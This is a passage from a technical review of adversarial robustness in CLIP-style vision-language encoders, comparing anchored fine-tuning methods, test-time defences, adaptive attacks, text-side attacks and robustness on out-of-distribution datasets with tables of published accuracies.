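Small shifts guarantee robustness, but a task can also stay robust under large shifts if they point in harmless directions. Nern and colleagues took encoders adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with ordinary class labels, then trained only a linear layer for each new task. The last three columns are percentages.

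| Encoder trained on | New task | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 | 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.0 | 16.0 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
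| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

Every image that met the theorem's condition withstood the attack, but so did many that did not meet it. The theorem therefore leaves out much of the robustness that carries over.

The algebra for new texts assumes that attacks barely move the feature along the anchors, but training ensures this only for images like the training images. The ImageNet encoder's failure on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, illustrates the problem. The encoder's sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet and 42 times higher on Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the change in the images, which they had enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 256 by 256. A new class name's closeness to the training texts doesn't help if the encoder is unstable on the new images.

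Measuring sensitivity requires no labels, so users can check it on their own images before relying on an encoder or deciding how to adapt it. The CIFAR-100 encoder was already stable on CIFAR-10, and retraining the whole encoder cut its robust accuracy on that dataset from 42.2% to 3.9%. Full retraining raised the ImageNet encoder's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from zero to 63.5%.

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, offer a reason why adversarial training produces stable features. They analysed simple two-layer networks on data in which each example contains only a few of many possible underlying features. Ordinary training lets each hidden unit respond to a mixture of these features, so an attack can also work through features that are absent from the example. Adversarial training leaves most units responding to only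 one feature, which limits the attack to the few that are present. A model that reuses these units can then learn a new task from clean data and still be robust.

Their result holds for training with class labels and for contrastive training on pairs of examples, with no text in either case. In the contrastive case, almost all the benefit comes from attacks on mismatched pairs. FARE has no mismatched pairs and still produces robust encoders, so this can't be the whole explanation for CLIP.

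### Tasks that never use a text

If robustness carries over only through text, it should help little in tasks that compare images with images. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested two such tasks in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. The first uses NIGHTS, a set of human similarity judgements. The encoder must decide which of two images people consider closer to a reference image, so guessing would score 50%. The second is to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar picture among 1,500 labelled ones.

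They fine-tuned the encoders on ImageNet at 4/255 and didn't train them on either task. They also applied FARE to DINO, an image encoder with no text encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the detection columns cover only the unsafe images, which the attacker tries to pass off as safe.

| Encoder | Similarity, clean | Similarity, 4/255 | Detection, clean | Detection, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
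| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 87.2 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 4.2 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 92.2 | 75.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.2 | 1.1 | 86.8 | 12.7 |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 84.4 | 67.1 |

Robustness can carry over to other tasks without text. DINO, which was trained without text, became about as robust on similarity judgements as CLIP fine-tuned with FARE after it was fine-tuned, also without text, to match its features for adversarial images to those for clean images. This supports the explanation that robustness carries over because the image features themselves stay stable under attack.

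TeCoA's lead on similarity is harder to explain, because it trains towards class names and NIGHTS tests things that class names leave out, such as pose, colour and the number of objects. Label text may produce stronger robustness in this test, as it does on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training in general suppresses patterns that people don't notice, which would also explain why both methods raise clean accuracy here.

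On detection, TeCoA loses more than 12 points of clean accuracy while FARE loses none. Croce and colleagues think FARE preserves the original features over a wider range of images. FARE's encoder also led to much better captions than TeCoA's when used in LLaVA.

The encoders also stayed robust after further training without attacks. When Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP encoders on clean NIGHTS images, robust accuracy rose from 74.3% to 85.6% for FARE and from 81.9% to 87.2% for TeCoA, which narrowed the gap between the two targets from 7.6 to 1.6 points. This fits the prediction that clean training is enough once the features are stable.

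These results are more reliable than those for spoken labels. Croce and colleagues ran APGD for 100 steps, found that more steps made little difference, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero at large enough budgets. But robustness carried over less well to some similarity judgements than to others. On BAPPS, which uses small image patches with various distortions, the best robust accuracy without further training was 29.2%, well below chance.

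### Where the robustness sits in the network

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found that most of the robustness comes from the earliest layers. They replaced the layers of the original CLIP one by one, starting from the input, with those of an encoder trained with FARE or TeCoA. On the object photographs in Caltech256, attacked at 4/255, replacing only the layer that reads the pixels with FARE's version raised robust accuracy from zero to 55.0%. Adding FARE's first attention layer, where image patches first exchange information, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing further layers added little. This is evidence against the idea that anchors work by organising meaning, because most of the robustness should then come from the later layers, which combine shapes and textures into objects.

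Replacing the later layers gradually lowered clean and robust accuracy on flower species. Nie and colleagues conclude that these layers overfit to ImageNet and that the early layers provide robustness by filtering out fine detail. Their method, R-Adapt, therefore keeps all of CLIP's weights. It blurs the image slightly and replaces or blends the first attention layer's output with a fixed one. They call this fixed output a "robustness anchor", but it isn't a target for image features and needs no text.

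One version of R-Adapt takes the fixed output from a plain white image and needs no training. It reached an average robust accuracy of 48.4% across 16 datasets, compared with 48.2% for TeCoA and 52.8% for FARE. A version that learns the fixed output from 2,000 attacked images reached 57.2%.

These accuracies are probably much too high. FARE lost only 3.4 points under attack at 4/255 in this study, compared with almost 29 points when Schlarmann and colleagues tested it on a similar group of datasets. The version without training also scored 48.4% under APGD but only 39.2% under plain PGD, although APGD should normally be at least as effective an attack. The attacks evidently missed many changes that would have worked. The experiment that replaced layers used the same kind of attack, so it is uncertain how much of the robustness comes from the first two layers.

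In a separate measurement that involved no attack, Nie and colleagues compared the first attention layer's outputs for pairs of unrelated photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 in the original CLIP, 0.98 with TeCoA, which trains towards class names, and 0.985 with FARE, which trains towards clean features. Both methods therefore changed this layer in nearly the same way, making it respond much less to the details of each picture. This supports feature stability as the common cause and suggests that the choice of target matters more in the later layers.

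## Using text anchors at test time without retraining

A defence can correct each image or its feature at test time without changing the encoder's weights. This suits people who can't retrain the encoder or who need to preserve its clean accuracy. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) notes that CLIP often serves as a frozen component in retrieval, detection and segmentation systems, and that adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and can reduce the encoder's accuracy on clean images. In tests on 16 datasets with ViT-B/32, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports average clean accuracy of 61.5% for the original CLIP, 40.3% for TeCoA and 59.8% for a test-time defence.

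Test-time defences make every query slower, and their robustness often depends on keeping the defence secret. In most studies, researchers attack plain CLIP and then measure how many of the attacked images are classified correctly with the defence in place. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that CLIP's weights are public, while operators usually keep their test-time defences private. In the few cases where researchers have tried adaptive attacks, which also target the defence, accuracy was much lower.

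### COLA: projecting onto the class texts

COLA, the method in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, starts from the idea that class texts mark out the useful part of the feature space. It removes the rest of the feature in three steps:

1. A language model writes 49 descriptions of each class, which join the usual "a photo of a" sentence to make 50 texts.
2. CLIP's text encoder embeds all the texts, and a singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of these embeddings. COLA keeps the top 256, half the number of dimensions in ViT-B/32's feature space.
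3. For each test image, COLA replaces the feature x̂ with its projection Π(x̂) = UUᵀx̂, where the columns of U are the 256 directions.

A small example shows what the projection can and can't do. Suppose the text anchors are (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "cat". The text subspace then consists of all vectors whose third coordinate is zero, and projection sets that coordinate to zero. The clean feature of a dog photo is (0.9, 0.3, 0.3). One attack adds (0, 0, 0.6) to this feature, which lies entirely outside the subspace. Another adds (−0.2, 0.3, 0.6), which lies partly inside it.

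| Feature | Cosine to "dog" / "cat" | After projection | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.905 / 0.784 | 0.949 / 0.822 | dog, dog |
| First attack: (0.9, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.688 / 0.596 | 0.949 / 0.822 | dog, dog |
| Second attack: (0.7, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.543 / 0.699 | 0.759 / 0.976 | cat, cat |

Projection completely undoes the first attack, but that attack did not change the answer. It removes the 0.6 component of the second attack but leaves the (−0.2, 0.3) that changed the answer from dog to cat.

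The same holds for any text t inside the subspace. The part projection removes is at right angles to t, so Π(x̂)·t = x̂·t. Projection also shortens the feature, which multiplies its cosine with every such text by the same factor and keeps the texts in the same order. The COLA paper uses this to prove that projection widens the lead of the correct class. However, the proof assumes that the correct class is still ahead after the attack. If the wrong class is ahead, projection widens its lead instead, from 0.16 to 0.22 in the example.

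The real subspace has only 256 dimensions, so the class texts lie slightly outside it and projection can change some predictions. But in the paper's ablation, adding projection to the rest of the method raises robust accuracy under PGD by only about three points at most.

### Matching several views to several descriptions

The rest of COLA compares sets of vectors instead of single vectors. It crops, flips or resizes the image to make four altered copies, which gives five views with the original. Each view and each of the 50 descriptions for a class carries a weight. For each class, COLA uses optimal transport to move the weight from the views to the descriptions with the smallest total distance. The distance from view n to description m is 1 − cos(Π(x̂ⁿ), zᵐ), where zᵐ is the description's embedding, and each distance is multiplied by the weight moved. COLA picks the class with the smallest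 total.

Suppose a dog class has two equally weighted descriptions, one of the ears and one of the legs, and the image has two views, one of the head and one of the body. If the distance is 0.2 from head to ears, 0.3 from body to legs, 0.6 from head to legs and 0.5 from body to ears, optimal transport matches head with ears and body with legs, for an average distance of 0.25. Averaging all four distances would give 0.40. Optimal transport therefore doesn't penalise a view for failing to match descriptions of things it doesn't show.

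COLA is supposed to give more weight to views with confident predictions, but in the published formula the weight grows with the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model is unsure. This may be only a misprint.

### Counterattacks without a text anchor

Test-time counterattack (TTC), the defence in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, uses no text to correct the image. It relies on an oddity called false stability: when someone adds a little random noise to an attacked image, the feature moves less than a clean image's feature would. TTC works as follows:

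1. It adds random noise n of up to 4/255 to the received image x and measures the relative shift ‖f(x+n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If the shift is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, it runs PGD for two steps to move the feature as far as possible from its starting point, again within 4/255. It then averages the changes from all the steps, with more weight on later ones.

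TTC moves the feature away from its starting point, which the TTC paper calls an anchor, but doesn't steer it towards the correct class. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) argues that escaping the adversarial region without such guidance distorts the content of the image. Consistent with this criticism, TTC lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five, the setting for attacks at 4/255. A user who doesn't know the attacker's budget can't tell how many steps to run, and the TTC paper advises no more than three.

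### A soft anchor from the model's own predictions

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, tried to give the counterattack a direction. Their method, SCC, first runs a short TTC warm-up and averages CLIP's class probabilities over several views of the result. It sharpens the average by raising each probability to the power 1/T, with T = 0.5, and rescaling them to add up to 1. The soft anchor is the sum of the class texts weighted by these probabilities:

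t_soft = Σₖ qₖtₖ

SCC then looks for a small change δ to the received image that maximises

4·[cos(f(x+δ), t_soft) − max over k ≠ ŷ of cos(f(x+δ), tₖ)] + ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖²

where ŷ is the class predicted after the warm-up. The bracket pulls the feature towards the soft anchor and away from the nearest text other than ŷ, and the last term is TTC's objective. Finally, SCC averages the class scores over two views of the corrected image.

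This calculation uses no label, so the result depends on whether ŷ is correct. The table shows the method applied to a dog photo, once with a correct prediction after the warm-up and once with a wrong one. The last two columns give each text's net weight in the bracket, ignoring the rescaling of the anchor to length 1 and assuming the nearest rival is "wolf" in the first case and "dog" in the second.

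| Average prediction (dog / wolf / truck) | After sharpening | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.78 / 0.20 / 0.02 | +0.78 | −0.80 |
| 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.20 / 0.78 / 0.02 | −0.80 | +0.78 |

In the second case, SCC pushes the photo away from "dog" and towards "wolf", which helps the attacker. Liu and colleagues prove that their correction increases the predicted class's margin over its strongest rival, but the predicted class may be wrong. SCC gives less weight to images with uncertain predictions, but that doesn't help when the wrong prediction is confident.

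Wrong predictions are probably common, since TTC alone gets only 39% of attacked images right at 1/255 and 21% at 4/255. This may be why the soft anchor adds little by itself. In the ablation on 16 datasets at 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 39.8%, while averaging over views raised it to 48.0%. Combining them raised it to 51.7%, so the anchor is more useful once averaging has improved the predictions.

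### Closed-loop prompting with a generic anchor

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds its anchor by embedding "a photo of a" followed by the class name for every class on the list, so the anchor doesn't depend on a prediction. Both CLIP encoders stay frozen, but the method still requires training two small networks, called adapters, on attacked images in advance.

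The first adapter turns the text anchors into extra inputs for the image encoder, which processes them along with the image patches. The second turns the resulting image feature into a shift in the wording part of the text prompt, and the text encoder computes new class embeddings from the shifted prompts. The first adapter then runs again with these new embeddings. The method repeats these steps for 32 views and gives more weight to views whose features agree with the others.

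The text anchor is only a starting point, because the final comparison uses class embeddings adjusted to the image. These adjustments seem to produce most of the loop's effect. On the texture dataset DTD, one pass raised accuracy from 38.5% to 54.5%, even though the image feature started within two millionths of its final position.

The 2026 paper also proves that the loop settles on a stable feature if each pass shrinks differences between features, and its measurements suggest that each pass does. This means repeating the loop won't make an attack worse, but it doesn't make the feature robust, because the bound on the final shift still grows with the image encoder's sensitivity to pixel changes.

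An ablation with 16 training images per class separates the anchor from the other parts. It gives robust accuracy in percent at 1/255.

| Parts in use | Caltech101 | DTD |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters or anchor | 84.5 | 35.6 |
| Both adapters, no anchor | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Both adapters and the anchor | 91.2 | 56.7 |
| Adapters, anchor and loop | 92.0 | 57.6 |

On Caltech101, the adapters hurt performance without the anchor but improve it with the anchor. On DTD, the anchor adds only one point. The 84.5% in the first row is far above the original CLIP's 14.7% on Caltech101, probably because of averaging over views.

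### Accuracy and running time

All four methods have published results for ViT-B/32 on the same ten datasets, under ten-step PGD at 1/255. The averages, in percent, are:

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.6 | 2.3 |
| TTC | 57.7 | 38.7 |
| COLA | 62.1 | 46.6 |
| SCC | 58.1 | 49.3 |
| Closed-loop prompting | 60.0 | 52.8 |

COLA raises clean accuracy, probably because 50 descriptions identify a class better than one sentence does. Closed-loop prompting preserves average clean accuracy, but its accuracy on individual datasets changes. It rose from 59.7% to 66.0% on ImageNet, the dataset used to train its adapters, and fell from 42.6% to 26.9% on satellite images.

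The papers' tests at 4/255 used different datasets, so methods can be compared only within the same test. R-TPT is an earlier defence that adjusts the text prompt for each image and combines predictions from many views.

| Test | Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets, ViT-B/32 | TTC | 54.1 | 16.7 |
| Nine datasets, ViT-B/32 | COLA | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| 16 datasets, ViT-B/32 | TTC | 56.0 | 20.6 |
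| 16 datasets, ViT-B/32 | SCC | 60.4 | 27.9 |
| Eight datasets, ViT-B/16 | R-TPT | 61.1 | 39.9 |
| Eight datasets, ViT-B/16 | Closed-loop prompting | 60.9 | 48.2 |

The COLA paper claims gains of more than 50 points over TTC on some datasets at this budget, but its results show no gain above 16 points. COLA's performance depends heavily on the encoder. At 1/255 on the same nine datasets, its robust accuracy was 46.2% with ViT-B/32 and 20.7% with ViT-B/16. AutoAttack lowered the ViT-B/16 figure only slightly, to 18.9%.

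Averaging predictions over several views of an image is a useful baseline for these methods. On the 16 datasets, averaging over nine crops and flips, with no anchor or counterattack, gave 33.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 7.8% at 4/255. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tested larger budgets and found that the same baseline had almost no robustness at 16/255.

Running times were measured on different graphics cards. Classifying ImageNet took 10 minutes with plain CLIP, 28 with COLA and 40 with TTC. In a separate test on DTD, SCC took 0.0125 seconds per image and TTC 0.012, a surprisingly small difference given that SCC runs a TTC warm-up before its own correction. Closed-loop prompting took 0.227 seconds with 32 views and 0.092 seconds with eight, with almost the same robust accuracy.

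These defences also work on top of adversarial fine-tuning. COLA raised FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 14.0% to 37.5% at 1/255 and left clean accuracy at about 50%. TTC raised robust accuracy to 31.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 44.8%. FARE was trained on TinyImageNet here, and the attacks did not take the added defence into account.

### Attacks made without knowledge of the defence

TTC and SCC explicitly assume that the attacker can't see what the user does at test time. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a later counterattack method, makes the same assumption and reports a 52-point gain over CLIP at 1/255. The COLA paper gives the attacker CLIP's weights and gradients but reports no attack through the projection and matching. Liu and colleagues say their tests of SCC include adaptive attacks, but they name only PGD and Carlini-Wagner (CW), both standard gradient attacks. Neither is adaptive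 unless it runs through the defence.

On PCAM, SCC classified 54.4% of clean images correctly and 70.0% of attacked ones. A proper attack on the complete system could not have raised accuracy, so this result, like Liao and colleagues' thermal results, shows that the attack was inadequate.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects image features without a text anchor. It flips and rotates the image, and if the resulting feature shifts point in similar directions, it corrects the feature along their average. Across 13 datasets, ATAC was more accurate on images attacked with PGD at 4/255 (80.9%) than on clean images (60.2%), and a much larger attack budget raised its accuracy further. Su and Balogh attribute this to the attack pushing each feature directly away from its correct class, a push that ATAC reverses.

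ATAC is less accurate against other attacks that leave weaker traces. On six datasets, its accuracy fell from about 81% to 54% when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer, and to 35% when it aimed for a chosen wrong class. Neither attack used knowledge of ATAC, so keeping a defence secret doesn't guarantee its published accuracy.

### Adaptive attacks

Su and Balogh also ran two adaptive attacks on TTC and two on ATAC. The more effective attack on TTC makes the counterattack move the feature as little as possible. The other raises both the classification loss and the distance the counterattack moves the feature. Against ATAC, one attack triggers the correction while raising the whole system's loss, and the other is designed to keep the correction switched off.

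To test closed-loop prompting, the 2026 paper used expectation over transformation, which averages the attack's gradient over several random sets of views. Without this averaging, an attacker may follow a gradient that only works for one set. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, under every adaptive attack on these defences, and under the ordinary attack on the same data where the papers report it. "16-shot" means the method learned from 16 images per class of the test dataset.

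| Defence | Test | Budget | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Six datasets | 4/255 | 16.5 | 1.3 and 2.8 |
| ATAC | Six datasets | 4/255 | 76.7 | 7.2 and 24.3 |
| Closed-loop prompting | Caltech101 | 1/255 | 86.9 | 79.6 (one sample), 73.1 (four) |
| Closed-loop prompting | DTD | 1/255 | 39.0 | 34.3 (one sample), 28.7 (four) |
| Closed-loop prompting, 16-shot | Caltech101 | 1/255 | 92.0 | 68.6 (one sample), 60.4 (four) |
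| Closed-loop prompting, 16-shot | DTD | 1/255 | 57.6 | 22.9 (one sample), 19.3 (four) |
| R-TPT | Caltech101 | 1/255 | – | 51.3 (one sample), 45.8 (four) |
| R-TPT | DTD | 1/255 | – | 15.7 (one sample), 12.8 (four) |
| R-TPT, 16-shot | Caltech101 | 1/255 | – | 65.9 (one sample), 57.4 (four) |
| R-TPT, 16-shot | DTD | 1/255 | – | 20.7 (one sample), 17.3 (four) |

TTC loses almost all of its robustness. The TTC paper describes an adaptive attack that includes a one-step version of the counterattack in the gradient, but gives no results for it.

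Closed-loop prompting holds up better, at a quarter of the budget. Its paper concludes that the robustness is not an artefact of misleading gradients, but the 16-shot results make this hard to accept. On DTD, the adaptive attack removed 35 points of accuracy with a single sample. The ordinary attack supposedly already had access to the whole system, so the one-sample adaptive attack should have given a similar result. Accuracy also fell further between one sample and four. Separately, running the ordinary attack eight times instead of once lowered 16-shot accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9% on Oxford Pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD. The headline figures are therefore probably well above the true robust accuracy.

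Neither COLA nor SCC has a published result against an adaptive attack. COLA's projection would do little to stop one. It is a fixed linear map, so PGD can differentiate through it and search for pixel changes that move the projected feature. If the resulting feature shift d lies in the text subspace, then Π(x+d) = Π(x) + d, so the projection removes none of the shift. Staying in that subspace doesn't meaningfully limit the attacker, because shifts outside it can't change how texts inside it are ranked.

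The five views would make the attack harder, but *T-VSS* (2026) notes that defences of this kind derive all their views from the attacked image, so the views share its perturbation. An attacker can therefore look for one perturbation that works on most of the views, as expectation over transformation does. A natural goal against SCC would be to make the prediction wrong after the warm-up, because the soft anchor would then strengthen the error.

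Such attacks can be quick. Su and Balogh count the extra computing time needed to attack ATAC as an advantage, but their adaptive attacks took about 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and less than 0.15 seconds against TTC.

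## Where anchored robustness breaks down, and how to detect it

Most robustness figures for anchored encoders come from tests on pictures of mostly everyday objects, where the attacker makes small changes to the pixels and leaves the texts alone. Robustness often drops sharply when one of these conditions changes.

### Attacks on the text

Text anchors are safe from attackers during training, but at test time users may supply the text, for example as search queries or captions.

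In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used CLIP's text encoder to classify news texts from the AG-News dataset. Changing one character per text cut the accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 74.4% to 44.7%. FARE doesn't protect against this attack because it trains only the image encoder.

Their defence, LEAF, applies FARE's loss to the text encoder:

L(S) = max over S′ within k character edits of ‖g(S′) − g₀(S)‖²

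Here S is the original text, g is the text encoder in training, and g₀ is its frozen original. LEAF trains with k = 1. To find a damaging edit quickly, it tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position that raises the loss most, and tries 50 random characters there. On ViT-B/32 this takes 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search that gives nearly the same robustness.

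The table shows ViT-L/14's accuracy in percent, with images attacked at 2/255 and news texts attacked by changing one character.

| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

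Adding LEAF to FARE lowers image robustness by only 1.6 points, probably because LEAF keeps clean text embeddings near their original positions, unlike AdvFLYP, which trains both encoders jointly.

LEAF's training attack also has to avoid edits that create new English words, since changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car". Without this rule, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, presumably because the text encoder learned to ignore differences in meaning.

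Attacking the image and the text together does more damage. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reports average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 on the image, BERT-Attack on the text, and Co-Attack on both. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) describes Co-Attack as changing the words first, then moving the image feature away from both the changed text and the clean feature.

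| Method | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 25.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 57.4 | 39.7 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 59.7 | 37.9 | 35.8 | 25.1 |
| Hierarchical method | 62.1 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 31.8 |

The hierarchical method beats FARE by between six and seven points in all three attacked columns, so its training against attacks on text embeddings doesn't seem to give special protection against changed words.

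The word-level results may understate robustness, because BERT-Attack replaces whole words and the new text may no longer describe the picture. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of word-level attacks changed the meaning of the sentence, so they changed characters instead. They did not test joint attacks, so it is unknown how well FARE and LEAF together would withstand one.

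### Steering a feature to a chosen text

The attacks above succeed if the encoder gives any wrong answer. An attacker may instead want a picture to match one particular text. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) reports success rates above 99% for such attacks on classification with ImageBind and AudioCLIP, a similar encoder for images, text and sound. The attacks also worked on thermal images and audio. Images made with OpenCLIP alone succeeded against ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time, so the attacker doesn't always need access to the target encoder.

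Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, used gradient descent on an image's pixels to match its feature to the embedding of an unrelated text. This worked for every image-text pair they tried, with changes too small to notice. CrossFire, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024), first converts the text into a picture or sound, then targets the embedding of that picture or sound. With pixel changes limited to 4/255, 76% of the pictures generated from the altered images showed the attacker's chosen subject, compared with 48% for an earlier attack that targeted the text embedding directly.

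Neither study reports testing an encoder trained to resist attacks. Dou and colleagues tried six defences, all of which process the input, for example by resizing, compressing or denoising it. When they halved the image size, CrossFire still had a success rate of about 97%.

Anchored encoders should be harder to steer toward a chosen text. In CLIP, a photo and its own caption typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so their unit-length embeddings are about 1.2 apart. Attacks at 2/255 typically moved FARE's features by about 0.44, so they probably can't make an image's features match a text's exactly. But the attacker only needs the chosen text to rank above the others.

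The closest available test comes from the AGFT study, in which Cui and colleagues pushed images towards a randomly chosen wrong class with a perturbation budget of 1/255. AGFT's accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 58.0%, and TeCoA's from 56.9% to 51.9%. Most of these attacks therefore failed to change the answer, but the budget was small and the results don't show how often the models predicted the chosen class.

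In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) repeated the exact-sentence attacks on LLaVA and added a larger perturbation budget. With FARE trained at 4/255, none of the 75 attacks succeeded at budgets up to 4/255, but 12% did at 8/255. But making LLaVA output an exact sentence is hard, and making it describe the wrong object may be much easier.

### Pictures far from the training set

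Average accuracy hides large differences between datasets. Cui and colleagues trained AGFT on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and measured the following percent accuracies under PGD at the same budget.

| Dataset | Guessing | CLIP, clean | AGFT, clean | AGFT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 88.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 2 | 41.2 | 33.4 | 24.1 |
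| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 45.4 | 25.1 | 16.3 |
| FGVC (aircraft types) | 1 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 7.9 |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 50 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 33.9 |

On satellite images, AGFT loses almost half of CLIP's clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is only six points above guessing. On tissue slides, its robust accuracy is 33.9%, compared with 0.1% for the original CLIP. Both are below the score of about 50% that an encoder would get, with or without an attack, by giving every slide the same answer.

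The poor results on satellite images and tissue slides may be partly due to their distance from the 1,000 ImageNet class names used as anchors, but that can't be the whole cause, because FARE uses no texts and also does badly. In the tests of *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, FARE cut clean accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images from 38.3% to 24.8%. Under attack it was 10.2% accurate, below TeCoA's 16.6%. Another possible cause is that all these methods trained on ImageNet's photographs, few of which look like satellite images.

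A change of image style alone harms robustness less than a change of classes. Under attack, AGFT kept 75% of its correct answers on both ImageNet photographs and sketches of ImageNet classes, but only 48% on aircraft types.

Adversarial fine-tuning may make encoders worse at fine distinctions because it makes them less responsive to small details. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* found that adding random noise to clean images changed the features of fine-tuned encoders much less than those of the original CLIP. This stability makes the encoders harder to attack, but it can also hide the small differences between types of aircraft.

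Starting from an encoder made for the field doesn't solve the problem. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* also tested a medical version of CLIP on three chest X-ray datasets, measuring AUC, the probability of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Under attack, TeCoA's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.685 on CheXpert, from 0.674 to 0.526 on ChestXray14, and from 0.602 to 0.483 on PadChest. The hierarchical method with two category trees scored higher under attack, at 0.724, 0.571 and 0.562.

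### Tasks that need what the text leaves out

Captions rarely record exact positions, counts or every printed word. More training data may not fix this. Malik and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder with a billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on attacked web images, using CLIP's text embeddings as targets, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They then trained LLaVA to use the new encoder, whereas FARE replaces the original encoder without this step.

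Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 76.6 on COCO captions with the large encoder, more than twice its score of 35.1 with FARE. But on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, its accuracy on clean images was 24.3% with the large encoder, 33.4% with FARE and 44.1% with the original CLIP. A language model trained to use the large encoder apparently couldn't recover the writing. The encoders differ in size and training, so the text targets may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy.

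Visual place recognition depends even more on visual details that captions omit. The system identifies where a photo was taken by finding the database photo with the nearest image features. Two street corners can fit the same caption, so the order of the distances between image features matters more than how well those features match any text. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, found that under an attack at 1/255, at most 0.2% of the top matches from two leading models were correct.

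Their defence, ARAFT, adds two terms to the model's original loss. One is FARE's distance to the frozen model's clean feature. They call this feature an anchor, but it comes from the same image and involves no text. The other uses a soft rank:

r = 1 + Σₙ σ( (d(q, p) − d(q, n)) / τ )

Here q is the feature of the attacked photo, p is the feature of another photo of the same place, and n runs over the features of the five nearest photos of other places. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, d is distance, and τ is 0.05. Suppose p is 0.6 from q, one photo of another place is 0.5 from q, and the other four are 0.9 from q. The nearest photo adds 0.88 to r and the other four add almost nothing, so r is about 1.89 and p effectively ranks second. The loss becomes large when r exceeds 1.5.

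The table shows the percentage of correct top matches for one model, SuperVLAD.

| Test set | Original, clean | ARAFT, clean | ARAFT, 2/255 | ARAFT, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 92.3 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 50.1 |
| MSLS | 68.9 | 59.4 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| SPED | 90.0 | 68.9 | 45.1 | 22.4 |
| Nordland | 85.7 | 68.7 | 24.7 | 3.7 |

ARAFT lost less than five points of clean performance on the validation set, but 17 to 21 points on SPED and Nordland, where the changes of season and lighting are far from the training data. A model that Kira and colleagues fine-tuned without attacks lost 6.5 points on Nordland, so most of the drop there comes from training for robustness.

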